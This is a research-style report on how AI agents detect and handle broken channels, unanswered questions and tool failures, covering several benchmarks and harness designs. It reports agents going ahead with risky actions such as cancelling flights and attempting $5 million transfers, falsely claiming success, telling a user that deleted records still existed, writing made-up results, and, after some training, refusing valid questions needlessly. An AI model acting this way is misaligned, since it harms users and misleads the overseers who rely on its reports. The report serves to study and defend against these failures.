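The comparison assumes that asking has already failed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an earlier stage, in which one person oversees several agents and checks on them only occasionally. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

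When an agent has asked its question, has no other work and the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if *q*(*h* + *w*/*a*) > *c*. Here *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *h* the cost of the person's time in answering, *w* the cost of each period of delay, *a* the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of the search. The person takes 1/*a* periods to appear on average, so *w*/*a* is the expected cost of waiting. In one example, *h* and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3 percent. With these values, if there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when they do, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

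An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In another of their examples, an extra piece of work raises the chance from 50 to 75 percent that the person has to answer, yet asking early is still the better choice. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is good. The furniture agent, for instance, should have checked the stock and asked about walnut before it booked the courier.

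When several agents have questions waiting, the best one to answer first depends on all the others. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than the cost of three simple rules. They also tested it on GPT-6.1 Sol agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11.2 percent compared with a policy that ignored the other agents, though the saving varied widely across the ten cases.

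The model assumes that the person will eventually answer. It excludes *a* = 0, which corresponds to a broken channel, and as *a* approaches zero, the best choice under the formula is to search almost without end. Wang and colleagues also list as a limitation that an agent in the model can never act on a guess. An agent can use the model while the person is only slow to answer, but it needs a time limit after which it compares the harm of a mistake with the harm of a delay.

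### Whether agents stop when they should

Evidence suggests that agents often go ahead when they should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a failed tool or two records that disagreed. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. It got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

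The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1 percent of those they should not. On pairs where the problem was a failed tool, scores ranged from 25.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1 percent for GPT-5.5. All these models are older than the best current ones.

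| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no harmful action and refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but gave no clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

A silent halt does less damage than a wrong action, but the customer doesn't know the agent needs anything from her. The behavior in the last row is the rarest and most dangerous. Agents often acted before they noticed the problem. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Noticing the problem did not always prevent failure, either. When the problem emerged during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence.

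The decision rule requires an agent to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm, but these agents refused or asked about as often in the relevant tasks that would change something, such as sending money (63 percent), as in those that only requested information (62 percent). Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A developer should therefore put spending limits in the harness, which can block any payment above a set amount until somebody approves it.

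Models also differ in what they do when information is missing. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models do 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a simulated user who could answer questions. Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking the user or stating their assumptions. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state theirs. If a travel plan assumes the user can drive without saying so, a user without a car might book a hotel before finding out.

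These habits can be hard to change with instructions. Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way each did least often. Use of that approach rose from 1.6 to 11.6 percent of runs in the larger model and did not change in the smaller one. The smaller model did respond to an instruction to use many decorative symbols, with that behaviour rising from 3.2 to 96.5 percent. Asking models about their habits isn't much help either, since their descriptions of their usual behaviour were right on only about half of the 23 measures.

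Neither benchmark tests what an agent does when the person stops replying. AgentAbstain counts asking a question as a success and ends the test there, while the simulated user in AgentHabit always replies. An agent could do well on both and still act on its own guess ten minutes after asking if no reply comes.

### Programs that ask questions nobody can answer

An agent may also run a program that asks a question when nobody is there to reply. Many commands, for example, ask for confirmation before they delete files or change a database. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these unanswered prompts in *RECEIPT*. If the harness has closed the program's input, the program finds no reply and usually falls back on a default. The program waits if the input is still open but nothing is entered.

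With closed input, 18 of 156 commands treated the lack of an answer as a no and skipped the requested action, but still reported success. Another 12 treated it as a yes and went ahead without the confirmation they would normally have required. In one case, a script deleted a database and reported success, and the agent told the user that the records were still there. With an open terminal, 123 of 125 commands waited for an answer. In paired tasks, an unanswered question at an open terminal made the agent use 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

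A script waiting for a reply in an open terminal can also treat unrelated input as the answer. One harness had already queued the agent's next command, an instruction to change folder, when a script prompted for input. The harness entered the command, the script took it as the reply, and the database was rebuilt when it shouldn't have been.

Yang and colleagues' software, also called Receipt, keeps the input open, reads from the operating system what each program is waiting for, and gives the agent the program's name and question. They tested it with five older open models in 225 runs where a program's question blocked the task. With closed input, the agents completed 153 runs and falsely claimed success in 34. With Receipt, they completed 176 and falsely claimed success in 9. With a version that interrupted the waiting program in the same way but didn't report the question, they completed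 162 and made 20 false claims, so part of the gain came from telling the agent what the program had asked.

The agent can now reply, but it may not have the authority to. It can reasonably confirm a download that its task requires. If the question is whether to delete a customer's records, the agent should pass it to the person responsible, and halt if it can't reach them.

### What to record when an agent halts

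A halt is useful only if somebody can pick up the task later, so the agent should leave a record with at least five parts, shown here for the cracked table.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent last received | "The top is cracked, please replace it," at 14:02. No reply to the walnut question sent at 14:10; no evidence that she received it |
| What it assumed | Delivery address is the one on the original order. No assumption about walnut |
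| What it did | Booked collection for Thursday; reserved a walnut table until Friday, 18:00 |
| What remains | Her decision on walnut, then payment and delivery |
| How to resume | Check the reservation, then ask again. Cancel the collection on Wednesday evening if she hasn't replied. Do not book a second courier |

The harness should record each action before it starts, as Joshi recommends, and add the result afterwards. If the software crashes in between, the record will show that the agent may have, for example, booked a courier. On restart, Joshi's harness labels such an action "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is more useful than calling it a failure.

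A record that the agent stopped can also be wrong. In all three of Joshi's tests, he interrupted a 30-second command and the harness immediately reported that it had aborted, but the command kept running and finished its work. The agent should therefore check what happened before it fills in the third part of the record.

The agent may also act while it waits for a person to take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes those actions among the things to measure in a handover, along with how long the person takes to respond and to gain proper control. For example, an employee who opens the customer's case on Friday needs to know that the agent cancelled the courier on Wednesday.

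Each halt should also have one recorded reason, such as "no answer" or "payment service failed". Otherwise, a task that stopped early can look finished. Joshi notes that if software handles an error internally and then stores the task as "completed", the task's history looks healthy.

"Call completed" has the same weakness, because a phone system normally uses the phrase for any call that connected and then ended. That includes calls with a customer who got her replacement, one who hung up in frustration and a voicemail system that recorded half a question. The agent's own statements are only slightly better evidence. In the tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, simulated callers had to stay on the line until the agent reported the actual result, because a promise to do something did not count. Even a reported result can be false, as happened in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who therefore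 checked the final state of the software instead.

A shop can do the same by comparing what the customer asked for with what its order system contains after the call. Suppose 1,000 calls end normally. In 80 the agent halted, in 40 it reached a voicemail system, and in another 30 it claimed to have made a change that isn't in the order system. The phone system will record 1,000 completed calls, but at most 850 succeeded, and fewer if some customers never heard the result.

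## Training models and building software to notice the failure

Developers can make an agent better at noticing a broken channel by training its model on missing and damaged input, or by having the harness detect faults and report them to the model. The usual training methods don't include such input, and they do little to teach a model to notice when something is missing.

### Why ordinary training leaves a gap

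In ordinary training, a model receives a question with its image and scores well if it gives the right answer a high probability. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can ignore the images and still score almost as well as one that uses them. The best score without the image is worse than the best score with it by exactly the amount of information that the image adds to the question.

The training penalty for not looking at an image can be small. Suppose 95 percent of the customers in a shop's training data who ask "Can you see the scratch?" attach a photo that shows one. A model that never looks, and always gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent, has an average loss only 0.29 bits per question higher than a model that looks and is always right. If only half the photos showed a scratch, not looking would add a full bit. More data of the same kind won't help, because the penalty per question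 stays the same. Real questions are often predictable too. In ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image 46 percent of the time.

Their second, simpler result is that if the training data contains no blank or mismatched images, the score does not depend on how the model responds to one, so training neither penalises inventing an answer nor rewards declining to give one. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model then answers as if it had been shown the most likely image for the question, though this fits the mirages that researchers have recorded. The argument should also hold for speech, since a model trained only on complete sentences has had no practice with incomplete ones.

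### Training a model to decline

Their remedy, support completion, adds the missing cases. They showed a model each of 3,000 questions four times, once each with the right image, a black rectangle, a different image of the same kind, and an image from another field. The model had to answer with the right image and decline with the other three. Before this, they trained the part of the model that connects images to text, teaching it to pick the right image for each question from among wrong ones.

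In 15 training runs across ten open models, the mirage rate on bad images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. The table shows the average of four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

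The last row shows the drawback on normal questions. This model's accuracy with the right images hardly changed (47.0 percent before training, 45.7 to 52.6 percent after), but needless refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent across runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, training cut mirages to 2.9 percent, but the model refused 44.3 percent of the valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and needless refusals after training by making the first piece of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent, with mirages at 10.3 percent.

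The mirage rate depended heavily on the training examples. Further training on valid images alone raised it from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding black rectangles to the training data eliminated mirages about black rectangles, but the model still produced mirages for 91.6 percent of wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77.3 percent. A voice model that has learned to handle silence may therefore still mishandle a sentence whose first half is missing.

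A failed upload differs from these examples too, because it delivers no image at all, not even a black one.

### Examples of absent sounds

In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) applied the same idea to sound. They gave a language model written captions of recordings and prompted it to list sounds that were absent. Given a caption about a woman talking as water pours, it listed a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog. They then used descriptions of both present and absent sounds to train a small adapter that converts audio into a form the language model can use.

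The test used questions such as "Is there a car horn sound in the audio?" When trained only on descriptions of sounds that were present, the model answered 66.3 percent correctly. When trained on the same number of examples, half of them about absent sounds, it answered 77.5 percent correctly. The share of "yes" answers, which had been too high, fell from 74.8 to 63.4 percent. Accuracy on general questions about recordings rose slightly, from 81.5 to 84.3 percent.

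Kuan and Lee did not study invented speech, so the effect on real speech is unknown. Training a model to recognize that a recording contains no dog sounds may not help it detect a missing word in a caller's sentence.

### Hallucination space projection

A developer can also change how Whisper works without retraining it. As Whisper writes a transcript, each layer of its decoder represents its current state as a long list of numbers. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) used clips without speech to compare the numbers when Whisper invented text with the numbers when it correctly wrote nothing. It identified the few directions in which the two groups differed most and removed the part of the decoder's state that lay along them. This raises Whisper's estimated probability that nobody is speaking, so its built-in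 safeguard discards more of the invented text.

Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, the share of clips with invented text fell from 31.3 to 2.4 percent. A gentler version, which acts only when Whisper's output already suggests there is no speech, reduced it to 3.7 percent. The table shows how each version of large-v3 performed on real speech in clear audiobook recordings.

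| Method | Clips without speech that produced text | Word error rate on speech | Speech recordings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Projection, only when speech is doubtful | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| WhisperX (voice activity detection first) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |

Voice activity detection did almost as well on noise without discarding any speech, so it is probably the better first choice for a phone agent. Projection can discard much more speech on harder recordings. With the medium-sized Whisper, even the gentler version discarded a tenth of them. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments for another check. On a live call, the harness could alert the agent that the caller may have spoken, so that it asks again.

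### A training set for broken conversations

Researchers have already tried several parts of a training set for conversational failures. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on paired recordings. One version replaces the words that contain the answer with silence or noise, while the other hides a minor word, such as "the", and leaves the question answerable. A model scores 1 for asking about the missing information, 0.5 for a general refusal and 0 for guessing. The overall score combines this with accuracy on the answerable versions so that a model that always asks gets zero.

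A model could listen well and still be bad at repair. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3 percent of the answerable questions in one collection but scored 1 out of 100 for repair. Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5 percent on the same collection and scored 63 for repair. It answered 65.7 percent and scored 11.2 on another collection with longer and more difficult recordings. All the models tested are well behind current ones.

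Training also needs a reward that does not encourage guessing. A speech recogniser is usually rewarded for matching the correct transcript, which it can often do by guessing likely words. *Grounded in Sound* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a reward from a second speech model, which scored how well the audio supported each possible transcript. In recordings of real meetings, the recogniser inserted 28.3 percent fewer unsupported words with close microphones and 22.3 percent fewer with a distant one. The overall error rate fell from 35.9 to 34.7 percent with the distant microphone and did not clearly change with close ones. However, the recogniser also missed more words. With the distant microphone, it inserted 1,004 fewer words but dropped 320 more.

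Training an agent for conversation requires rewards over several turns. In *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), one audio model plays a caller while another learns to be the agent. The agent gets a reward for completing the task, plus 0.1 for each tool call that works and minus 0.1 for each that fails. It learns by comparing four attempts at the same task. With the completion reward alone, only 16 percent of these groups of four gave it something to learn from, because nearly all the attempts failed alike. Adding the tool-call rewards raised that to 99.6 percent. The agent's success rate on the voice benchmark by Ray and colleagues rose from 24 to 53 percent.

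| Part of the training set | Status |
|---|---|
| Questions with right, blank and wrong images | Ahmed and colleagues used them in training |
| A reward for words that the audio supports | Xiong and colleagues used it in training |
| Rewards during simulated phone calls | Fan and colleagues used them in training |
| Spoken questions with the key words hidden | Huang and colleagues used them for testing |
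| Calls with lost audio or absent callers, and penalties for both detection errors | Proposal |

To train an agent to notice missing speech, a developer could record a caller saying, "If it can't get here by Friday, cancel it," and make a second version without the first half. The developer should reward the agent for checking the delivery date in the complete version. In the broken version, the developer should reward it for asking what came before "cancel it" and penalize it for cancelling. A third recording should contain a caller who says only "cancel it", and the developer should penalize the agent if it treats that line as faulty.

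The broken call and the third recording can produce the same transcript. A model that receives only text would get the same input with two different correct responses, and could learn only which response is more common. The training examples need to include the audio or a report of missing packets.

The rewards in SpeechGym would also need to change. A cancellation counts as a successful tool call even when the caller didn't want it, so the agent would gain 0.1 for the mistake. Comparing the shop's records with the correct outcome for the final reward would reveal the error, but the developer should also make the 0.1 reward depend on whether the caller wanted the action.

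The share of broken turns in the training data affects how often the agent asks whether something went wrong. Suppose one turn in 100 is broken in real calls, but half the training examples are. If a crackle is three times as common on broken turns, hearing one would mean a 75 percent chance of a fault in training but only about 3 percent in real use. If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a needless question, the agent should ask only when the chance of a fault is above 10 percent. Training that penalizes the two errors in that ratio would teach the agent to ask at every such crackle, and in real use about 97 percent of those questions would be needless.

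If broken turns are more common in training than in real use, the developer can make them rarer in training or change the penalties. When half the training examples are broken, the correct penalty for a needless question is 11 times the penalty for a missed failure, even though a missed failure does 9 times as much harm. This is because working turns are 99 times as common as broken ones in real use, and 99 divided by 9 is 11.

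### What the harness and the model can each detect

The harness can detect many faults directly by counting packets, timing silences, reading error codes and comparing the number of photos a customer selected with the number that arrived. These checks take little computing power and work the same way with any model. The harness can also act when the model has stopped responding. But it can't easily detect when a message doesn't make sense. If a caller answers "blue" when the agent asks for her postcode, there may be no fault for the harness to detect, because every packet may have arrived and every program may have worked.

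The model is much better than software at noticing that "blue" doesn't answer a request for a postcode. It can also notice when a customer mentions a photo she forgot to attach, or when a caller is repeating herself because the agent misheard. But it can miss damage to a message that still makes sense, such as "cancel it".

It therefore seems best to let the harness detect transmission faults and the model detect replies that don't fit the conversation. They still need a rule for what happens when either finds a problem, because a model can ignore a warning.

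### When the harness should overrule the model

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests SilentGuard, a harness that checks results against invariants, which are rules that any correct result must obey. Suppose a shop's agent looks up how many oak tables are in stock, and the stock system ignores the word "oak" and returns 42, the total number of tables. SilentGuard also requests the number of non-oak tables and the total. The oak and non-oak counts should add up to the total, but the faulty system returns 42 for all three. If the check fails again on a repeat, SilentGuard withholds the number and accepts only an answer that has passed the check.

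Across seven open models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to faulty requests from 74.0 to 1.7 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from agents saying they could not determine the number. Correct answers to those requests also fell, from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. If a quarter of requests are faulty, SilentGuard lowers the share of tasks that agents answer from 90 to 67 percent, and the share of those answers that are wrong from 24.6 to 3.3 percent. Per 1,000 tasks, that is about 200 fewer wrong answers and about 30 fewer correct ones.

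Warnings worked much less well. When the harness made the same check but only warned the model, 70.1 percent of answers to faulty requests were still wrong. Adding permission to say the number could not be determined cut this to 18.2 percent, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent. Newer models given both the warning and the permission also differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol wrong 2.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 35.9 percent.

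Dip and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse when the harness warned it. On kinds of fault absent from its training, its wrong answers fell from 73.3 to 6.7 percent. The model still depended on the check, however. When a faulty system gave consistent but false answers, the check found nothing and the model was wrong every time. The full SilentGuard has the same limitation. On six new kinds of fault, some of which the check could not detect, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent.

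A harness can detect some conversation faults with certainty. If the customer's browser sent one photo and the model's request contains none, something has failed, and the harness can hold the request back. A gap in the audio is weaker evidence, because the caller may have been silent. When a check might be wrong, SilentGuard only issues a warning, and a voice agent's harness should usually do the same. The harness can be stricter about actions that are hard to undo, for example by blocking a cancellation until the caller confirms it.

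### How the delivery of an error message changes behaviour

If the harness only informs the model, it matters where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gave open models reports of failed tool calls and varied how the reports were delivered. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct it if the error message pointed to a mistake in it, or stop and tell the user if access was forbidden.

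Five of six models retried the call after a temporary fault at most 37 percent of the time when the error stayed in the tool's result, where software normally puts it. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary faults and correctable mistakes.

But removing the failed call caused a different problem for Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of the errors it could not fix when they appeared in the usual place, but after only 2 percent when the failed call was removed and a note and advice were added to the earlier user message. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user turn after it, the model stopped every time. Stronger wording did not have the same effect as a new turn for a smaller Llama model, which did not stop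 in any of 60 cases when told "Do not call any tool again" but stopped in 59 of 60 when the message came in a new turn.

Woo and colleagues then built software that detected errors and added these notes automatically. Success after explicit errors on the ToolMaze benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. There was no measurable change on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8 percent of the explicit errors in ToolMaze, because it had to infer the kind of fault from the wording. A program that knew the exact fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its advice in the tool's result. The harness should therefore report the specific fault whenever it can.

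In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 and wrote a file of made-up results in 5.

Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only when repeating the action is safe, since retrying a payment can do harm.

### A combined design

These results suggest a design in which the harness adds a short channel-status message after each message from the person. The harness should keep the original message, put the status in a new turn and describe only what it has measured.

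| What the harness finds | Status message |
|---|---|
| Missing packets | "About one second of audio was lost just before 'cancel it'." |
| A failed upload | "The customer selected one photo. No photo arrived." |
| An interruption | "Playback stopped after 'Thursday'. The safety warning did not play." |
| No fault | "No transmission fault detected." |
| A fault in the monitoring software | "Channel status unknown." |

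The last two messages are there because a monitor that reports only faults sends nothing both when the line works and when the monitor has crashed. If no status arrives, the model should treat the status as unknown. Customers can type "No transmission fault detected" in a chat, so the harness needs to mark its own messages in a way that customers can't copy.

In the lamp example, the harness sends the first message in the table and blocks the cancellation tool. The agent asks what came before "cancel it", learns about the Friday condition and leaves the order alone, because the lamp will arrive on Thursday. If the caller had said only "cancel it", she could have confirmed that, and the harness would have unblocked the tool.

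The model also needs a way to report problems to the harness. If a caller answers "blue" to a question about her postcode, the model could call a tool that records the mismatch. The harness could then check the audio, count the failed attempt and offer the keypad. The report gives the harness evidence it can't get from packets, and the harness still controls the limits on retries and risky actions.

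This combination is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts comes mainly from tool failures rather than phone calls. Developers would have to test the position and wording of the status message with their own model, because what worked best varied between models.

The design would still miss failures in which transmission is normal and the message makes sense. A speech recogniser can transcribe a slammed cupboard door as "Thank you" with no packets lost. A patient's brother can answer her phone and agree to everything. A caller's phone can report that it played the whole warning when her loudspeaker was off. If a recogniser turns "fifteen chairs" into "fifty chairs" on a perfect line, the harness will report no fault and the model may not flag the order as odd, so the agent still has to read the number back.

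## Testing agents with deliberately broken channels

A developer can test such safeguards by breaking the channel on purpose. The developer then knows what the caller said, which part never reached the agent and when the fault began, whereas in a real call nobody may know that half a sentence went missing. The main benchmarks for voice agents already add noise and drop audio, but they score how well the call goes, so an agent can do well on them without noticing a fault.

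### What τ-Voice measures

τ-Voice, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. GPT-4.1 plays the caller from written instructions, and speech synthesis gives it a voice. The two sides exchange audio in steps of a fifth of a second, so they can talk over each other. Afterwards, software compares the company's database with the one a correct call would have produced. In one call, the agent claimed to have corrected the address on a customer's orders when it had changed only her profile, and it failed the task.

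In the clean version of the test, callers have American accents and there are no interruptions. The realistic version adds street or indoor noise, a car horn or barking dog about once a minute, coughs, asides such as "hold on", and dropped audio. Its five callers include people with Bengali, Sichuanese, French and Maharashtrian accents. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text, where it could reason for as long as it needed, and the voice models did much worse.

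| Company | Tasks completed, clean audio | Tasks completed, realistic audio | Caller's turns answered | Coughs, asides and murmurs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 81% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 100% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 91% | 57% |

The last two columns, both for realistic audio, show the trade-off between answering callers and ignoring other sounds. Google's and xAI's models ignored irrelevant sounds more often than OpenAI's, but they also failed to answer callers more often. The trade-off isn't fixed, since xAI's model did better than Google's on both measures, but xAI's model also interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns.

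Google's model left about a fifth of turns unanswered, up from 4 percent on clean audio. Ray and colleagues write that it failed to answer nearly a third, but that figure comes from a score that averages how often the model replied (81 percent) and how often it stopped talking when a caller interrupted (56 percent).

An unanswered turn doesn't show why the agent didn't respond. In one call, the agent asked which of two problems to deal with first, and the caller said, "Jigsaw first." The agent said nothing for five seconds, until she spoke again. It may have missed her words, taken them for background speech, or still been working. The benchmark records "no response" in each case.

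Two people reviewed 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the voice models could complete over clean audio but not realistic audio. They blamed the agent for 43 of the failures, including 16 that began with a mishearing and 4 in which it didn't detect speech or went silent. But they labelled only the first serious mistake in each call, and their labels don't distinguish mishearings the agent suspected from those it didn't.

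τ-Voice therefore measures task success under degradation, and not whether an agent can diagnose the fault. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, gives an example in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*: the network drops a few frames in mid-sentence, and the agent makes up the rest. If the agent happens to guess correctly, it can still pass. An agent that told the caller the line was failing and arranged a callback would normally fail, because the database would be unchanged.

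The benchmark also can't test whether an agent notices that its own words were lost. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to the audio, so the channel from agent to caller never breaks.

### Later scores

Voice models have improved quickly since then. Ray and colleagues report that the best score rose from 30 percent, for an OpenAI model of August 2025, to 67 percent, for an xAI model of April 2026 that can reason during the call. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs a newer version, τ-Voice 2.0. In October, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reported 74.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and 71.6 percent for Grok Voice 3.0. By early December, three models scored higher than both on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*: Gemini 4 Live at 75.0 percent, Phonic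 1 at 79.9 percent and Phonic 1.1 at 82.8 percent.

These scores depend on the set-up as well as the model. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, Artificial Analysis gave xAI's April model 52.1 percent, compared with 67 percent on Sierra's own leaderboard. Version 2.0 also has fewer tasks, a stronger model playing the caller and only two caller voices, and its scores aren't comparable with those from version 1.0. The improvement is large, but these figures don't show its exact size.

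Artificial Analysis also excludes calls lost to infrastructure errors and runs them again, according to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology page. This is fair for comparing models, since a model shouldn't lose marks for a failed server. But it means the benchmark doesn't score how agents behave in the calls that come closest to a real channel failure.

### Why 2 percent packet loss can mean two different things

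Real networks tend to lose audio frames in bursts, so a realistic test has to group its losses too. If each frame had an independent 2 percent chance of being lost, nearly all the gaps would be a single frame long, and almost none would remove a word.

The Gilbert-Elliott model, developed at Bell Labs in the early 1960s, produces such bursts with two states. The line delivers frames normally in the good state and loses some or all of them in the bad state. Before each frame, a line in the good state has a chance *p* of moving to the bad state, and a line in the bad state has a chance *r* of moving back. The line therefore spends a share *p*/(*p* + *r*) of its time in the bad state, and each visit lasts 1/*r* frames on average.

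The table compares two lines that lose every frame in the bad state and none in the good one. Each frame lasts 20 milliseconds, and the call lasts five minutes.

| | Short bursts | Long bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the bad state (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance of leaving it (*r*) | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Frames lost | 2% | 2% |
| Average burst | 2 frames (41 ms) | 20 frames (408 ms) |
| Bursts per call | about 147 | about 15 |
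| Bursts of at least 300 ms | one in about 85 calls | about 7 per call |

At an ordinary speaking rate of three words a second, 300 milliseconds is about one word. The first line clips the edges of sounds every two seconds or so, so the caller sounds rough but her words are still recognisable. The second is clean for about 20 seconds at a time and then loses a whole word, which could be "not" or "Thursday". An agent should tolerate the first line and ask questions on the second, so a test that reports only "2 percent loss" omits the most important detail, which is how long each gap lasts.

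τ-Voice falls between the two, though closer to the first. Its bad state lasts 100 milliseconds on average and loses a fifth of what passes through it, and each drop removes 150 milliseconds of audio. In a three-minute example call there were 12 drops, or about 1.8 seconds of audio in total. Losses like these will mostly remove syllables and short words. They will hardly ever remove a clause as long as "If it can't get here by Friday". Ray and colleagues also added dropped frames together with noise and muffling, which cost 4 percentage points on the shop tasks, so their results don't separate the effect of lost audio from the rest.

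### EVA-Bench and the problem of judging from transcripts

EVA-Bench, by Bogavelli and colleagues, covers some of what τ-Voice leaves out. It has 213 scenarios, and its simulated caller listens to the agent's audio. Testers can vary accent, background noise and connection quality one at a time. To pass on accuracy, an agent has to complete the task, follow the company's policy and say codes and amounts correctly. To pass on experience, it has to move the conversation along, keep its answers short and speak at the right moments.

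None of the 12 systems in the original study passed more than half of its trials on both. They were also inconsistent. The share of scenarios that a system passed at least once was typically 44 percentage points higher than the share it passed every time, so a single run of a scenario is weak evidence of how well a system handles it. Riley reports that Grok Voice 3.0 has since reached 74 percent on accuracy. Bogavelli extended the benchmark beyond English in December 2026, in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*.

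EVA-Bench lowers an agent's timing score if it fails to answer and leaves the call hanging. The score doesn't record whether the agent detected a fault or told the caller about it, so an agent that heard nothing is treated the same as one that heard the caller and crashed.

A tester could fill this gap by giving the transcripts to a language model and asking how well the agent recovered. To test how reliable such judgments are, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and three people score 242 calls about shopping and phone service. One measure was how often the agent achieved the caller's goal after a speech recognition error. The main human rater gave the phone-service calls 0.05 out of 1 on this measure, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.27 and GPT-5 0.32. Both models also scored the shopping calls too high.

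The models also miscounted the turns each recovery took. In the phone-service calls, their averages were 0.4 and 0.9 turns, although a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. People found this hard too, and the three raters' averages for one set of calls were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Both judges are now old models. Newer ones may count better, but they won't fix an unclear definition of recovery.

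Singh and colleagues say their benchmark does not model prolonged silence or missed chances to respond, because a text transcript doesn't contain the timing. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents*, from November 2026, introduces software that evaluates the recording itself, because a transcript can look complete and still leave out what happened. A recording helps only if it captures what the caller heard, since one made at the agent's end will include a safety warning that the caller's phone never played.

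### A test of channel awareness

A test of whether agents notice broken channels could combine the best parts of these benchmarks. It would inject faults at known times and record both ends of the line. Each broken call would be paired with a working call that is identical until the fault begins, so any difference in the agent's behaviour would probably be due to the fault.

| Broken call | Matched working call | A good response to the broken call |
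|---|---|---|
| The line drops "If it can't get here by Friday" and delivers "cancel it" | The caller says only "cancel it" | Ask what came before |
| The line fails while the caller is looking for her order number | She is silent for just as long, then reads it out | Try another route, such as a text message |
| Her phone stops playing the agent's voice during a safety warning | She hears it and says she'll fix the bookcase to the wall | Ask her to confirm it, then send it in writing |
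| The recogniser turns a slammed door into "Thank you" | She says "Thank you" | Ask for a clear "yes" before charging her |
| A photo fails to upload in a chat | The photo arrives | Ask for it again |

In the fourth pair, an agent that receives only text gets the same input in both calls, so it should ask for a clear "yes" each time. The tester shouldn't count that question as a false alarm. The tester can use the pair to find out whether an agent that hears the audio can do better.

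The tester should run each pair with and without the harness's status messages. If an agent asks about the missing clause only when a message reports lost audio, the harness detected the fault and the model acted on the message. That may be good enough for a shop, but the shop needs to know what the agent does when the harness misses a fault.

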